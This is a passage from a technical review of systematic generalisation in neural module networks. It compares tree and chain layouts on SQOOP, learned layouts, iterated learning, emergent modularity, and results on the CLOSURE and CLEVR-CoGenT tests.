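| Tree, Find modules | near 100 | 99.8 ± 0.2 | not run |
| MAC | 86.3 ± 10.0 | 84 ± 4 | not run |
| SyncNet | not run | not run | 72.9 ± 2.1 |
| FiLM | 65.3 ± 4.6 | 70 ± 2 | 67.8 or lower |
| Transformer | not run | not run | 67.8 or lower |
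| Chain | little above 50 | not run | not run |

### Why the tree generalises

The tree differs from the general-purpose networks in two ways. It has no LSTM to read the question, and it has a particular layout. The chain has no LSTM either and did worse than FiLM and MAC, so the layout must be what matters.

In the tree, the B module always receives the picture features, whichever object comes first in the question. When "A left of B" appears in the test, the A and B modules therefore do what they did in training. Only the "left of" module receives something new, a pair of outputs it hasn't received together before. The test scores suggest that this module learned a rule about positions, which works for all 36 training pairs at once. It could have memorised the pairs instead, since nothing in the layout prevents the object modules from passing on which object they found. Bahdanau and colleagues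 designed the tree so that modules 1 and 2 could learn to locate objects and module 3 could learn to reason about locations regardless of what is there.

In the chain, the input to the B module depends on which object came first. At *k* = 1 each object is the partner of one other object on average, so the B module may have trained only on the output of, say, the K module and never on that of the A module. It also has to pass on the first object's location along with information about B. Such a network can fit the training set by treating each pair as a special case, and nothing in training favours a more general solution. The shortcut gives the B module direct access to the image, which removes part of the problem.

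The random draw makes the chain's task even harder. At *k* = 1, about 13 of the 36 objects are expected never to come second in a training question, because no other object drew them as a partner. In the chain, their modules have therefore never received another module's output. Hadley's strong grade of systematicity covers this situation. The tree has no difficulty with it, because an object's module does the same job in either position.

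If this account is right, the tree's accuracy should fall when the pictures are unfamiliar. D'Amario and colleagues made a version of SQOOP in which each training picture shows only the two objects in the question, so an object's module never sees that object alongside any it isn't paired with in a training question. The tree's accuracy at *k* = 1 fell from nearly 100 per cent to 84 ± 2 with Find modules and 88.5 ± 0.5 with Residual modules. MAC also fell, from 84 to 66 per cent, while FiLM rose from 70 to 77. The tree was still the most accurate, but a good layout helps only as long as each module's inputs stay close to those it trained on.

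### More pictures or more pairs

All the training sets contain a million examples, so the volume of data can't explain any of the differences so far. At *k* = 1, the tree generalised and the chain didn't, though both trained on the same kind of examples, so the difference comes from architecture. MAC improved from 86 per cent at *k* = 1 to over 99 per cent at *k* = 18 because the training data was more varied.

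The weaker networks might do better at *k* = 1 with ten million training examples instead of one million. D'Amario and colleagues tested something close to this on a related data set of handwritten digits that vary in colour, size and lighting, where training covers only some of the 450 combinations of attributes. They increased the number of examples from 210,000 to 2.1 million and kept the combinations the same. Accuracy on new combinations did not improve on either of the two tasks they tried, which is what we would expect from the argument about inductive bias. However, they ran each network only once on the larger training set and stopped some runs early, although the training error had levelled off.

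Willems and colleagues found that networks without a hand-made layout can generalise better when each object is paired with more partners (*k*) in training. Every network was near-perfect on the pairs it had trained on, at every *k*. On new pairs, SyncNet, the best of them, got 72.9 per cent at *k* = 1, 81.1 at *k* = 2 and 96.3 at *k* = 4, so four partners out of a possible 35 were nearly enough for a suitable network. From *k* = 8, the leading networks, including FiLM and the Transformer, performed about equally well. These models are small, with up to a few million parameters, so the results don't show whether a much larger network would need fewer partners.

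### What the designers already knew

The tree network succeeds because its designers, who knew how the answer is structured, specified which word controls which module and made the network process the two objects separately before comparing them. FiLM and MAC had to learn this from examples. D'Amario and colleagues consider a direct comparison impossible for this reason, and Willems and colleagues left module networks out of their study partly because they generalise well on SQOOP only when the layout and parametrisation are set by hand.

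This objection doesn't apply to the comparison between tree and chain, because the designers also fixed which word controls which module in the chain. The chain's layout was wrong for the task, and it performed worse than networks without this help. Built-in structure therefore helps little unless it matches the task.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, reached a similar conclusion mathematically. One of their simplest data sets has eight objects, one for each combination of large or small, square or circle, and red or blue. The input gives an object's three features and a unique label. Part of the output depends only on the features, and another part is a response unique to that object. If a network gets the first part from the features alone, training on four different objects is enough 91 per cent of the time, whereas a network that relies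 on the unique labels has to be trained on all eight.

They then worked out exactly what gradient descent does in linear networks, which only multiply their inputs by learned weights and add them up. Four results bear on SQOOP:

- A network with all its connections in place always mixes the two routes, for every data set in the family they studied.
- Splitting only the output between two modules reduces the mixing, but the feature-based answers still depend in part on the unique labels.
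- Splitting both input and output, with features on one side and labels on the other, gives a fully systematic solution.
- If even one label-type output ends up with the feature-based ones, the module behaves like the unsplit network again.

To check this outside linear networks, Jarvis and colleagues trained convolutional networks on pictures of three handwritten digits side by side. Each network had to name each digit and also classify the whole number as one of a thousand classes. Only a network with separate layers for the two outputs learned to name digits in a way that generalised well to new pictures.

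Taken literally, the theory implies that systematic generalisation requires a perfect division of labour. MAC's three successful runs on SQOOP are evidence against so strict a reading, because nobody assigned its cells to words. MAC's success depended on luck, however, and a designer can remove that dependence by supplying the right layout. Bahdanau and colleagues also investigated whether training can find the layout reliably.

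The right layout isn't always enough either. On the handwritten-digit tasks, D'Amario and colleagues gave every network the correct layout, but accuracy was still very low when training covered few combinations. It rose by up to 15 points when they replaced the single image-processing network at the start with a separate one for each type of attribute, such as colour or size. Using a separate one for every individual value, such as "red", did less well, so the designer also had to choose how finely to divide the work.

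### From three-word questions to sequences

SQOOP is a much simpler task than translating sentences. Its questions all have the same three-word form, so one layout works for all of them, and a network never has to work out the structure of a new sentence. It also doesn't test productivity, because no test question is longer than the training questions. Bahdanau and colleagues later built CLOSURE, a test with more complex questions.

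The reasoning about which part of a network receives which input may also apply to recurrent encoders, which are wired much like the chain. When an LSTM reads "jump twice", the effect of "twice" depends on the network's state after "jump", and in SCAN's "jump" split the network never trained on "twice" following that state. Lake and Baroni's finding that the representation of "jump" ended up far from those of the other verbs is consistent with this explanation. This is only an analogy, however, because those experiments did not vary the layout while keeping the parts the same.

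A Transformer has no fixed layout, since attention can link any two words, but it could still learn to compute in a tree-like way. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*. In a tree-structured computation, the representation of a phrase such as "red apples" depends only on the words inside it. They therefore compared a phrase's vector in a full sentence with its vector when the Transformer could not attend to anything outside the phrase. For each sentence, they searched for the bracketing that minimised these differences and scored it against random bracketings.

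They trained Transformers with two to six encoder layers on three sequence tasks. COGS turns English sentences into logical formulas, a version of PCFG applies nested operations to lists of symbols, and GeoQuery is a set of questions about US geography. Seven of the eight encoders became more tree-like during training. On COGS and GeoQuery, the tree score predicted accuracy on the compositional test better than accuracy on ordinary test data did. On PCFG, accuracy on ordinary test data already predicted compositional accuracy perfectly.

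A sequence model can therefore move towards the layout that worked on SQOOP without anyone building it in, and models that do so tend to generalise better. But Murty and colleagues compared snapshots taken throughout training, when a network changes in many ways at once. Testing whether tree-like computation causes the better generalisation would require imposing it on a sequence model while keeping everything else the same, as Bahdanau and colleagues did with their three modules.

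## Can a network learn the right structure for itself?

The tree network solved SQOOP because its designers had chosen its layout and parametrisation by hand. In the second half of the study, Bahdanau and colleagues had the network learn either the layout or the parametrisation during training, while they kept the other fixed. It often learned the wrong one, especially at *k* = 1, where having the right one mattered most.

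### Learning the layout

In the first set of experiments, X, Y and R still control modules 1, 2 and 3, and the network only has to choose between the tree and the chain. It holds a trainable probability *p* for the tree, computes an answer with each layout and combines the two:

P(yes) = *p* × P(yes | tree) + (1 − *p*) × P(yes | chain)

Bahdanau and colleagues started *p* at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and trained each version five times. They considered even 0.1 a lucky start, because harder tasks have exponentially many possible layouts. The table shows the average test error, in percent, with the final value of *p* in brackets.

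| Starting *p* | Residual, *k* = 1 | Residual, *k* = 18 | Find, *k* = 1 | Find, *k* = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31.89 (0.08) | 3.99 (0.59) | 47.54 (0.00) | 5.11 (0.02) |
| 0.5 | 1.64 (0.56) | 0.19 (0.99) | 0.78 (0.94) | 0.17 (1.00) |
| 0.9 | 0.16 (0.96) | 0.12 (1.00) | 0.41 (1.00) | 0.11 (1.00) |

The starting value had the largest effect. Networks that started at 0.9 always kept the tree, and those that started at 0.1 found it only in three of the five runs with Residual modules at *k* = 18. From an even start, networks with Find modules always moved to the tree, while those with Residual modules did so at *k* = 18 but not at *k* = 1.

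The formula suggests why. Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that the tree and the chain give to the correct answer. The training signal for *p* is proportional to *a* − *b*, so it disappears when both layouts fit the training questions equally well. At *k* = 1, a chain can fit all 144 questions by treating each pair as a special case. At *k* = 18, it has to fit 2,592 questions, so the tree is more likely to fit them better than the chain does. Residual modules may make memorising easier because each word has its own convolution weights, but the study did not test this explanation.

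One result in the table looks odd. Networks with Residual modules that started at 0.5 and trained at *k* = 1 never settled on a layout, yet they made only 1.64 per cent errors. Bahdanau and colleagues tested the two layouts in these networks separately and found that the tree was right about 99 per cent of the time and the chain about 60 per cent. If *p* is 0.56, and the tree gives the right answer a probability of 1 while the chain gives a wrong answer a probability of 1, the network still gives the right answer a probability of 0.56. It therefore answers correctly, but with little confidence. The log loss, which penalises a low probability on the correct answer, was 0.27 for these networks and 0.03 for those that started at 0.9. Accuracy alone would not have shown that nearly half of the network's computation was unsystematic.

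### Learning which word controls which module

In the second set of experiments, the layout is always the tree, and each module learns how much weight to give each of the three question words. The weights are positive, add up to 1, and start out fairly even. The researchers used only Find modules here, because mixing words in Residual modules would mean averaging whole sets of convolution weights.

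These networks got 27.19 ± 16.02 per cent of test questions wrong at *k* = 1, 2.82 ± 8.18 per cent at *k* = 2 and 0.16 ± 0.12 per cent at *k* = 18. The average at *k* = 2 comes from nine nearly perfect runs and one with an error rate of 26 per cent. MAC, which also learns where to attend, had an error rate below 1 per cent in only one of ten runs at *k* = 2.

To measure how well a network had separated the two object words, Bahdanau and colleagues defined an attention quality score:

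κ = min over *w* in {X, Y} of [ max over *m* in {1, 2} of αₘ,*w* / (1 − αₘ,R) ]

Here αₘ,*w* is the weight that module *m* gives to word *w*. Dividing by 1 − αₘ,R removes the effect of attention to the relation word. The score κ uses the higher of the two modules' values for each object word, then keeps the lower of the two results. Suppose the weights on X, R and Y are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in module 1, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 in module 2. The highest values are 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86 for X and 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.80 for Y, so κ is 0.80. The hand-designed tree scores 1. If both modules divide their attention evenly between X and Y, the score is 0.5, and if both give Y no weight, it is 0.

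At *k* = 1, the networks that generalised well mostly had high scores. At *k* = 2, many generalised well with a score of only about 0.6. MAC showed a similar pattern, and its perfect runs always scored close to 1. However, the right attention was not enough for MAC. When the researchers fixed half its cells on X and the other half on Y, it did worse than in its own successful runs.

The training questions may explain why one extra partner matters so much. At *k* = 1, if A's partner is Q, every training question that starts with A ends with Q, so both object modules could attend to A alone and the network could still answer by learning that A goes with Q. At *k* = 2, A might have the partners Q and T. A network that ignored the second word would treat "A left of Q" and "A left of T" as the same question, although they often have different answers. The network therefore has to use the second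 word, and once it does, the tree layout makes the general solution easier to find.

Bahdanau and colleagues conclude from these failures at *k* = 1 that systematic generalisation may require regularisers or priors. They found the result at *k* = 2 encouraging because it suggests that a module network may need only a little help, such as slightly more varied data.

### Why modules fail to specialise

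The theory by Jarvis and colleagues explains why training alone pushes a network only weakly towards the right structure. They define systematic generalisation as learning a part of the data with a lower rank (fewer independent patterns) than the whole. In their eight-object example, the features have rank 3, but the unique labels raise the rank of the whole data set to 8.

A linear network learns such data as a sum of modes, each linking a pattern in the input to a pattern in the output. If the feature-based output uses two of the three features and the labels have strength 1, the formulas give modes of strength 9/8, 3/8 and 1/8. With a hidden layer, the network learns the strongest modes first, and one of these links size in the input to size in the output. The input contains size twice, once as a feature and once in the labels, because four of the eight labels belong to large objects.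 Gradient descent uses both. In this example, the feature supplies eight ninths of the answer about size and the label supplies the other ninth. A new object has an unfamiliar label, so the label's share of the answer is unreliable.

A module has the same problem if any of this extra information reaches it. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module that should learn to recognise red. If many red things in its training pictures are Ferraris, it will learn to rely partly on the Ferrari logo. If many red things carry the label "car", it may look for car-like features when the question is about a red ball. In SQOOP at *k* = 1, the second object word has a similar effect, because it always accompanies the first. The theory does not explain how training could keep such correlations away from a module.

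### Iterated learning

One proposed solution, iterated learning, comes from research on how languages evolve. Each learner learns a language from the previous learner's output. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2008 experiment by Simon Kirby and colleagues in which people learned random names for moving coloured shapes and passed on what they remembered. Within a few generations the names became regular but too general, such as "tuge" for anything that moved horizontally. When the experimenters repeated the experiment but removed duplicate names between generations, the names developed meaningful parts, such as the prefix "l-" for blue and the suffix "-plo" for bouncing.

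Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to module networks in *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, where VQA stands for visual question answering. One network, the program generator, translates each question into a layout. Another, the execution engine, assembles the modules accordingly and answers the question. Layouts are the language that passes between generations, and each generation has three phases:

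1. The two networks train together. The generator receives a reward for layouts that lead to correct answers, and it also trains on a few correct layouts written by the designers.
2. The generator writes layouts for a large set of questions.
3. A new generator trains briefly on these layouts, and then a new execution engine trains on the new generator's layouts.

The brief training in the third phase is the learning bottleneck. A regular system of layouts is easier to learn than a set of exceptions, so the exceptions tend to disappear.

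Vani and colleagues tested this on SHAPES-SyGeT, a set of simple questions about coloured shapes in a three-by-three grid. Training covers 7 of the 12 question templates, including "is a square above a red shape" but not "is a red shape above a square". With 20 correct layouts, their best module network answered 60.5 per cent of questions from the held-out templates correctly after normal training, and 85.8 ± 15 per cent after iterated learning. With all 135 layouts, one for each distinct training question, iterated learning raised accuracy from 69.2 to 97.1 per cent. Every network fitted the training data perfectly, so iterated learning helped by changing which solution the network found.

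However, the gain depended on the module design and how the network was trained. With 20 layouts, another module design improved only from 61.6 to 64.8 per cent. The best network fell to 58.6 per cent when each generation did not start with a new execution engine, and to 63.0 per cent without spectral normalisation, which limits the size of the generator's weights.

On CLEVR, a much larger data set, iterated learning reached about 96 per cent with 100 correct layouts, whereas earlier methods had used 1,000 or 18,000 for similar results. Vani and colleagues also tested it on CLOSURE, whose questions recombine parts of CLEVR's questions. It helped on six of the seven question types with both module designs they tried, although results varied widely between runs. On GQA, a set of questions about real photographs, iterated learning raised the score of a network with 4,000 correct layouts from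 45.5 to 48.0 per cent, almost matching the 48.6 per cent of a network trained normally with all 943,000.

In these results, the network did not find its structure entirely on its own. Vani and colleagues acknowledge that training was still infeasible without any correct layouts, so they supplied a small share of the correct layouts and used iterated learning to extend it.

Jarvis and colleagues (2026) explain the process in linear networks. A learner that stops early has learned the strong modes but not the weak ones. Its outputs become the next learner's targets, so the weak modes weaken with each generation and take even longer to learn, until they vanish. This requires a hidden layer. Without one, all the modes grow from the start, so stopping early damages the useful ones too, and after enough generations nothing remains. The theory also shows that a single generation with a well-chosen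 stopping point is not always enough, because a weak mode can start to grow before the strong ones have finished.

In this theory, iterated learning makes the outputs as regular as a hand-made split between modules would, but it does not do the same for the inputs, so the network still uses the unique labels to work out the features. This problem shrinks as the number of features grows. By the formulas, the labels supply 1/9 of the answer with three features and 1/1,025 with ten. Jarvis and colleagues call this weak systematicity, since it is complete only in the limit of many features. This gives some support to the view that scale helps, although the theory covers only linear networks and assumes that the first generation's data has some regular structure.

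### Finding modules from data alone

*Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) examines when a network can recover modules through training, without having them specified in advance. A "teacher" network solves each task with a different mixture of a few hidden modules, and a "student" network of the same kind is trained only on the teacher's inputs and outputs. The paper proves that a student that fits the training tasks perfectly can also solve every other mixture if three main conditions hold. The training tasks must include every module, the modules must not split into groups that are never mixed with each other, and the student must not be larger than the teacher. A student with more modules than there are training tasks can use one module per task and learn nothing about what the tasks share.

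Under these conditions, the number of training tasks needs to grow only in proportion to the number of modules, not the number of combinations. However, the proof assumes unlimited examples of each task and a student that already combines modules the same way as the teacher. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to language models. It proves that, under certain conditions, worked solutions contain enough information to recover the separate skills and how intermediate results pass between them.

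A network without built-in modules needs far more data than one with them. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained ordinary networks with four inputs and four outputs, where each output depended on only one input. The networks learned the task but mixed the four inputs internally. Weight decay did not separate them, because it penalises mixed and separate connections equally. When the researchers added random noise that grew with each unit's activity, the networks developed four separate channels. A penalty on squared weights multiplied by squared activity had the same effect without noise.

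The amount of data needed for separate channels to emerge grew exponentially with the number of inputs. Qian and colleagues estimate it at about *D* × *m*^*D*, where *D* is the number of inputs and *m* is the number of examples needed to learn a function of one input. If *m* is 10, four inputs need about 40,000 examples, whereas a learner given the structure in advance could manage with about 10. Their regulariser therefore biases a network towards the modular solution, but the network still needs this much data to find it. In another experiment, networks built with separate channels generalised well beyond their training data.

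Separate connections do not guarantee useful modules either. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), forcing a network's connections into clusters reduced its accuracy and did not make the clusters specialise. Making groups of neurons compete during training worked better, and individual groups came to respond to categories such as dogs or vehicles. Groups learned to work on their own when only a few were active at a time, but became specialists that relied on one another when many were active.

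## What the modules pass to one another: the CLOSURE test

A module network can have the right layout and still give wrong answers, because each module has to work with the output of the modules before it, and a new question may connect modules that never worked together in training. Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019) found in *CLOSURE* that how much this reduces accuracy depends on what the modules pass to one another. They compared two networks with the correct layout on one type of new question. The network whose modules passed on whole feature maps got 44.8 per cent right, and the one whose modules passed on a single vector got 91.5 per cent right.

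### CLEVR questions and their programs

CLOSURE extends CLEVR, which Justin Johnson and colleagues released in 2016. CLEVR's pictures show cubes, balls and cylinders in two sizes, eight colours and two materials. Its 700,000 training questions come from templates and ask whether something exists, how many there are, what property an object has, or whether two objects share a property.

Much of the difficulty comes from how a question identifies its objects. A simple phrase uses only adjectives, as in "the big red cube". A spatial phrase uses position, as in "the cube left of the ball", and a matching phrase uses a shared property, as in "the cube that is the same colour as the ball". "And" and "or" can join phrases.

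Every question has a program, a small tree of functions that computes the answer. Take the question "There is another metal object that is the same size as the green cube; does it have the same colour as the small rubber ball?" Its program works like this:

1. Start with all the objects, keep the green ones, then keep the cubes, and check that exactly one is left.
2. Apply the function *same_size*, which returns every other object of that cube's size.
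3. Keep the metal ones, check that one is left, and look up its colour.
4. In a separate branch, start again with all the objects, find the small rubber ball and look up its colour.
5. Apply *equal_color* to the two colours.

A module network has one module for each function and connects the modules as the program specifies. CLEVR has many programs with *same_size* and many with *equal_color*, but none with both. CLOSURE adds questions whose programs use both functions.

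### Seven new kinds of question

In CLEVR, matching phrases never occur in comparison questions, never combine with "and" or "or", and never contain a spatial phrase or appear inside one. Bahdanau and colleagues found seven templates in which replacing a spatial phrase with a matching one produces a question CLEVR could not generate. The questions use CLEVR's vocabulary and images, so only the combinations are new. In the test names, "mat" stands for a matching phrase and "spa" for a spatial one.

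| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| embed_spa_mat | Is there a cube that is the same colour as the thing behind the ball? |
| embed_mat_spa | Is there a cube behind the ball that is the same colour as the cylinder? |
| compare_mat | The question about the metal object and the rubber ball |
| compare_mat_spa | The same, but ending "as the ball left of the cylinder" |
| and_mat_spa | What colour is the thing that is behind the ball and is the same size as the cube? |
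| or_mat | How many things are balls or cubes that are the same size as the cylinder? |
| or_mat_spa | How many things are balls behind the cube or cylinders that are the same size as the red thing? |

Each test has 3,600 questions. For comparison, the researchers also tested every network on the CLEVR questions closest to each test, such as the same question with a spatial phrase instead of the matching phrase.

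### Tensor modules and Vector modules

The researchers started from what they call the Tensor module, designed by Johnson and colleagues in 2017. It applies convolutions with its own weights to the feature maps (grids with a list of numbers in every cell) from the modules before it, and outputs another feature map. Only the module at the start of each branch receives the picture. In early experiments these modules often did much worse in new arrangements, and the researchers suspected that the feature maps held too much information.

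They therefore designed the Vector module, which borrows FiLM's way of scaling and shifting features. It computes its output in three steps:

1. It joins the embedding of its function to the vectors *h*ₗ and *h*ᵣ from the modules before it. Zeros fill the place of a missing input.
2. From this list, a small network computes the scales γ₁ and γ₂ and the shifts β₁ and β₂.
3. These adjust two convolutions over the picture features *x*, and max-pooling reduces the result to a vector:

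*a*₁ = ReLU(*U*₁ ∗ (γ₁ ⊙ *x* + β₁))

*a*₂ = ReLU(*U*₂ ∗ (γ₂ ⊙ *a*₁ + β₂) + *x*)

*h* = maxpool(*a*₂)

Max-pooling keeps the largest value of each feature and discards its position in the grid, so the output is one list of 128 numbers for the whole picture. All the modules share the convolution weights *U*₁ and *U*₂, and each receives the picture directly. The network in the main experiments applies two rounds of these convolutions before pooling.

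A narrow interface could help because the modules learn only from the final answer. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020) points out that such training does not guarantee that a module will learn its intended operation. In CLEVR, the "or" module only ever combines sets that came from simple or spatial phrases. A feature map has room for traces of how the network found a set, and the "or" module may come to rely on these traces, which are different when the set comes from a "same size" phrase. A short vector has less room for them, and it needs to hold only what the next module should look for, because that module also receives the image.

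### What the networks scored

To write the programs, Bahdanau and colleagues trained a recurrent sequence-to-sequence model with attention on all 700,000 pairs of CLEVR questions and programs. They tested the module networks with this model's programs and with the correct ones. They also tested NS-VQA, a 2018 system that turns the picture into a list of objects and runs the generated program on that list with ordinary code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

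| Test | FiLM | MAC | NS-VQA | Vector, generated programs | Tensor, correct programs | Vector, correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| embed_spa_mat | 93.4 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 97.2 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
| embed_mat_spa | 62.0 | 76.8 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 79.3 | 98.7 |
| compare_mat | 66.2 | 65.3 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 90.7 | 98.5 |
| compare_mat_spa | 65.8 | 66.2 | 95.4 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 98.4 |
| and_mat_spa | 41.4 | 63.7 | 33.3 | 32.5 | 64.9 | 86.3 |
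| or_mat | 34.4 | 75.2 | 69.5 | 64.9 | 44.8 | 91.5 |
| or_mat_spa | 35.2 | 70.4 | 50.4 | 47.4 | 47.9 | 88.6 |
| Average | 56.9 | 73.8 | 77.2 | 75.6 | 73.8 | 94.4 |

Every network scored about 90 per cent or more on the closest CLEVR questions, except FiLM, which scored 75 per cent on those nearest to or_mat_spa. The general-purpose networks, FiLM and MAC, therefore did much worse on six of the seven CLOSURE tests than on similar CLEVR questions. FiLM did no better than guessing on the two "or" tests, where the researchers made the answers 1, 2 and 3 equally common. Tensor modules with the correct programs did no better on average than MAC, which had no programs.

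Later general-purpose designs have improved little on MAC. In *Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering*, Yamada, D'Amario and colleagues (2022) found that a standard Transformer scored 97.4 per cent on CLEVR but 57.4 on CLOSURE. *Learning to Reason Iteratively and Parallelly for Complex Visual Reasoning Scenarios* (2024) reports 75.6 on CLOSURE for a network that runs several operations in parallel at each of nine steps.

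### Wrong programs and unreliable modules

NS-VQA runs its programs with ordinary code and gets 100 per cent on CLEVR, so its errors on CLOSURE come from the program generator, the model that writes the programs. The generator did well on four of the tests but not on the three that use "and" or "or". On or_mat, NS-VQA's score had a standard deviation of 28 points across runs, so the random starting values made a large difference. These failures resemble those on SCAN, which is unsurprising, since the generator is the same kind of network and also turns a sentence into a sequence of symbols.

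Replacing the generated programs with the correct ones raised the Vector network's score from 32.5 to 86.3 on and_mat_spa and from 47.4 to 88.6 on or_mat_spa. On the four tests without "and" or "or", it gained at most four points.

The Tensor modules fail for a second reason, which correct programs don't fix. On or_mat, correct programs raised the Tensor network's score only from 34.1 to 44.8. The Vector modules almost always matched their scores on the closest CLEVR questions, except on and_mat_spa, where they scored 86.3 compared with 98.1. This may be because the "and" module in that test probably takes the output of a matching function directly, whereas in the "or" tests a filter such as "cubes" usually comes in between.

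### Which feature of the Vector module matters

Vector modules differ from Tensor modules in three ways: they receive the picture directly, they share weights, and they max-pool their outputs. To test these differences separately, Bahdanau and colleagues built two more networks. One gave every Tensor module the picture, and the other used the Vector module's shared weights without max-pooling, so that each module's output stayed a feature map. Both networks scored lower on the new questions than on CLEVR, and the researchers concluded that max-pooling is a key cause of the Vector module's success.

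The second comparison does not fully isolate the effect of pooling. Without pooling, a module's output could no longer set the scales and shifts of the next module, so the researchers joined it to the image features instead. This network was also less accurate on CLEVR itself, at 94.8 per cent against 98 per cent for the others.

Other work suggests that a narrow interface is neither always enough nor always necessary. Vani and colleagues found that Vector modules did very poorly on their coloured-shapes test, which they think is because the task needs detailed spatial information that pooling tends to remove. Yamada and colleagues built modules from Transformer layers and got 95.4 per cent on CLOSURE with the correct programs. Each of their modules reads and rewrites the same set of 150 tokens, of 768 numbers each, and passes it on.

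Willems and colleagues tested a different restriction in SyncNet. Its modules all write to one shared channel, and each has a phase, a direction that changes during the computation. A module receives another's message in full only if their phases are aligned. Accuracy on SQOOP fell when they froze the phases, but a version that chose messages by their content did as well as the original when trained from scratch. They attribute the accuracy to the division into modules rather than to synchrony.

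A network can also limit the information that reaches each step without using programs. *Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering* (Bogin, Subramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that computes which objects each phrase in a question refers to, using only the two shorter phrases that make it up. The network learns from the final answers alone how to split each phrase. It got 96.1 per cent on CLOSURE. When each word's representation already included information from the rest of the question, accuracy on CLEVR barely changed, but accuracy on CLOSURE fell to 87.5 per cent and varied widely between runs.

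This network did have other help, including an object detector trained on 5,000 labelled scenes. Bogin and colleagues also pointed out that embed_mat_spa is ambiguous. In "a cube behind the ball that is the same colour as the cylinder", either the cube or the ball could match the cylinder, but CLOSURE's answers always assume that the ball does. When they accepted either reading, as long as a network used it consistently, MAC's average was 72.4.

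### Repair with 36 examples per test

Bahdanau and colleagues also investigated how easily a few examples could correct these failures. They took networks already trained on CLEVR and continued training them on a mix of CLEVR questions and 36 questions from each test, 252 in all. They repeated the new questions 300 times so that they made up about a tenth of the data. For the networks that use programs, they either supplied the programs for the new questions or had the generator search for them by trial and error, with a reward for each correct answer.

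With programs supplied, NS-VQA scored 100 per cent on every test, and the Vector network matched its CLEVR accuracy on six. When the models generated their own programs, both matched their CLEVR accuracy on the same six tests but failed on and_mat_spa, where NS-VQA scored 51.2 per cent and the Vector network 40.8 per cent. They failed there because the generator gave the right kind of program such a low probability that the search never tried it.

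MAC improved on every test where it had been weak, including and_mat_spa, where it rose from 63.7 to 93.0. But it stayed 5 to 20 per cent below its target on most tests, and its score of 80.7 on compare_mat had a standard deviation of 18 points. Networks with programs adapted almost perfectly or not at all, while MAC always adapted but often only in part. MAC's partial adaptation resembles the way recurrent networks gradually improved on SCAN when they received more "jump" commands.

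### The conflict with SQOOP

The modules of the tree network that solved SQOOP also passed feature maps to one another. On CLOSURE, modules of this kind failed even when given the correct programs. Bahdanau and colleagues noted this conflict and left explaining it to future work.

The tests differ in how much a program can vary. All SQOOP questions use the same layout, so a new question never changes the order of module types. The layout is also only two modules deep, so a feature map carries little information about earlier modules. CLOSURE programs are longer, and the set that reaches an "or" module may have passed through a "same size" module that never came before "or" in training. On this account, feature maps work reliably only while the arrangement of modules stays the same, but none of these studies tested this by varying only the depth or shape of the programs.

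### How finely to divide the modules

D'Amario and colleagues examined another design choice, the number of separate modules. A module network has three stages: an encoder that extracts features from the picture, the intermediate modules that the program arranges, and a classifier. At each stage, a designer can use one network for everything, one for each group of related functions, or one for each function.

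On the handwritten-digit tasks, where one encoder per group had worked best, dividing the intermediate modules helped less, and dividing only the classifier didn't help at all. The researchers then tried separate encoders on CLEVR-CoGenT, a version of CLEVR that tests new combinations of shape and colour. In training, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In testing, the two sets of colours are swapped. Giving the Vector network eight encoders, for groups such as colour, size and spatial relations, raised its accuracy on the new combinations from 73.2 to 77.3 per cent overall, and from 40 to 52 per cent on questions about an object's shape. Its accuracy on the familiar combinations fell from 98.0 to 94.4 per cent.

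On CLOSURE, the same change made the Vector network worse on all seven tests, and its score on or_mat fell from 91.5 to 70.3. This was the researchers' only experiment in which the arrangement of modules differed between training and testing. They suggest that having more separate modules allows more possible networks, so the networks that new questions require may be further from those in training. They describe the experiment as a pilot and don't claim to have established the cause.

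The table compares the two kinds of novelty, with CLOSURE scores averaged over the seven tests. The Transformer results come from Yamada and colleagues. Every network except the standard Transformer had the correct programs.

| Network | New shape and colour pairs (CoGenT) | New arrangements (CLOSURE) |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor modules | 72.7 | 73.8 |
| Vector modules, one encoder | 73.2 | 94.4 |
| Vector modules, eight encoders | 77.3 | 80.6 |
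| Standard Transformer | 78.9 | 57.4 |
| Transformer reading the program | 81.7 | 64.5 |
| Transformer modules in a chain | 80.6 | 90.9 |
| Transformer modules in a tree | 80.1 | 95.4 |

The networks rank quite differently in the two columns. Modules make a large difference when the functions occur in new arrangements, but on new pairs of shape and colour a plain Transformer does as well as any of the modular networks. D'Amario and colleagues' results suggest that generalising to new pairs depends mainly on the encoder.

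Yamada and colleagues also varied the number of Transformer modules in the chain version. With one module for each of CLEVR's 26 functions, the network got 90.9 per cent on CLOSURE. With 12 modules, it got 93.7 per cent when each module covered a group of similar functions and 93.0 per cent when the groups were random. Accuracy fell to 68.4 per cent when the 12 modules were assigned by position in the program, regardless of function. Each module therefore needs a fixed set of functions, but the set can include several unrelated ones.

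Even well-designed modules with correct programs depend on what the training questions cover. Rahimi, D'Amario and colleagues (2023), in *D3*, trained networks on CLEVR-style questions in which counting always involved colour and size, and existence always involved colour and shape. When they swapped these pairings for testing, Vector modules with the correct programs scored only 45.4 per cent, about the same as MAC's 46.6. They then replaced 30 per cent of the training questions with simpler ones about a single property, such as "Is there a shiny object?", which paired both kinds of question with every property. With the same total number of questions, the Vector network's score rose to 66.7 per cent and MAC's to 71.1.

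## CFQ, COGS and PCFG, and how to measure the difficulty of a split

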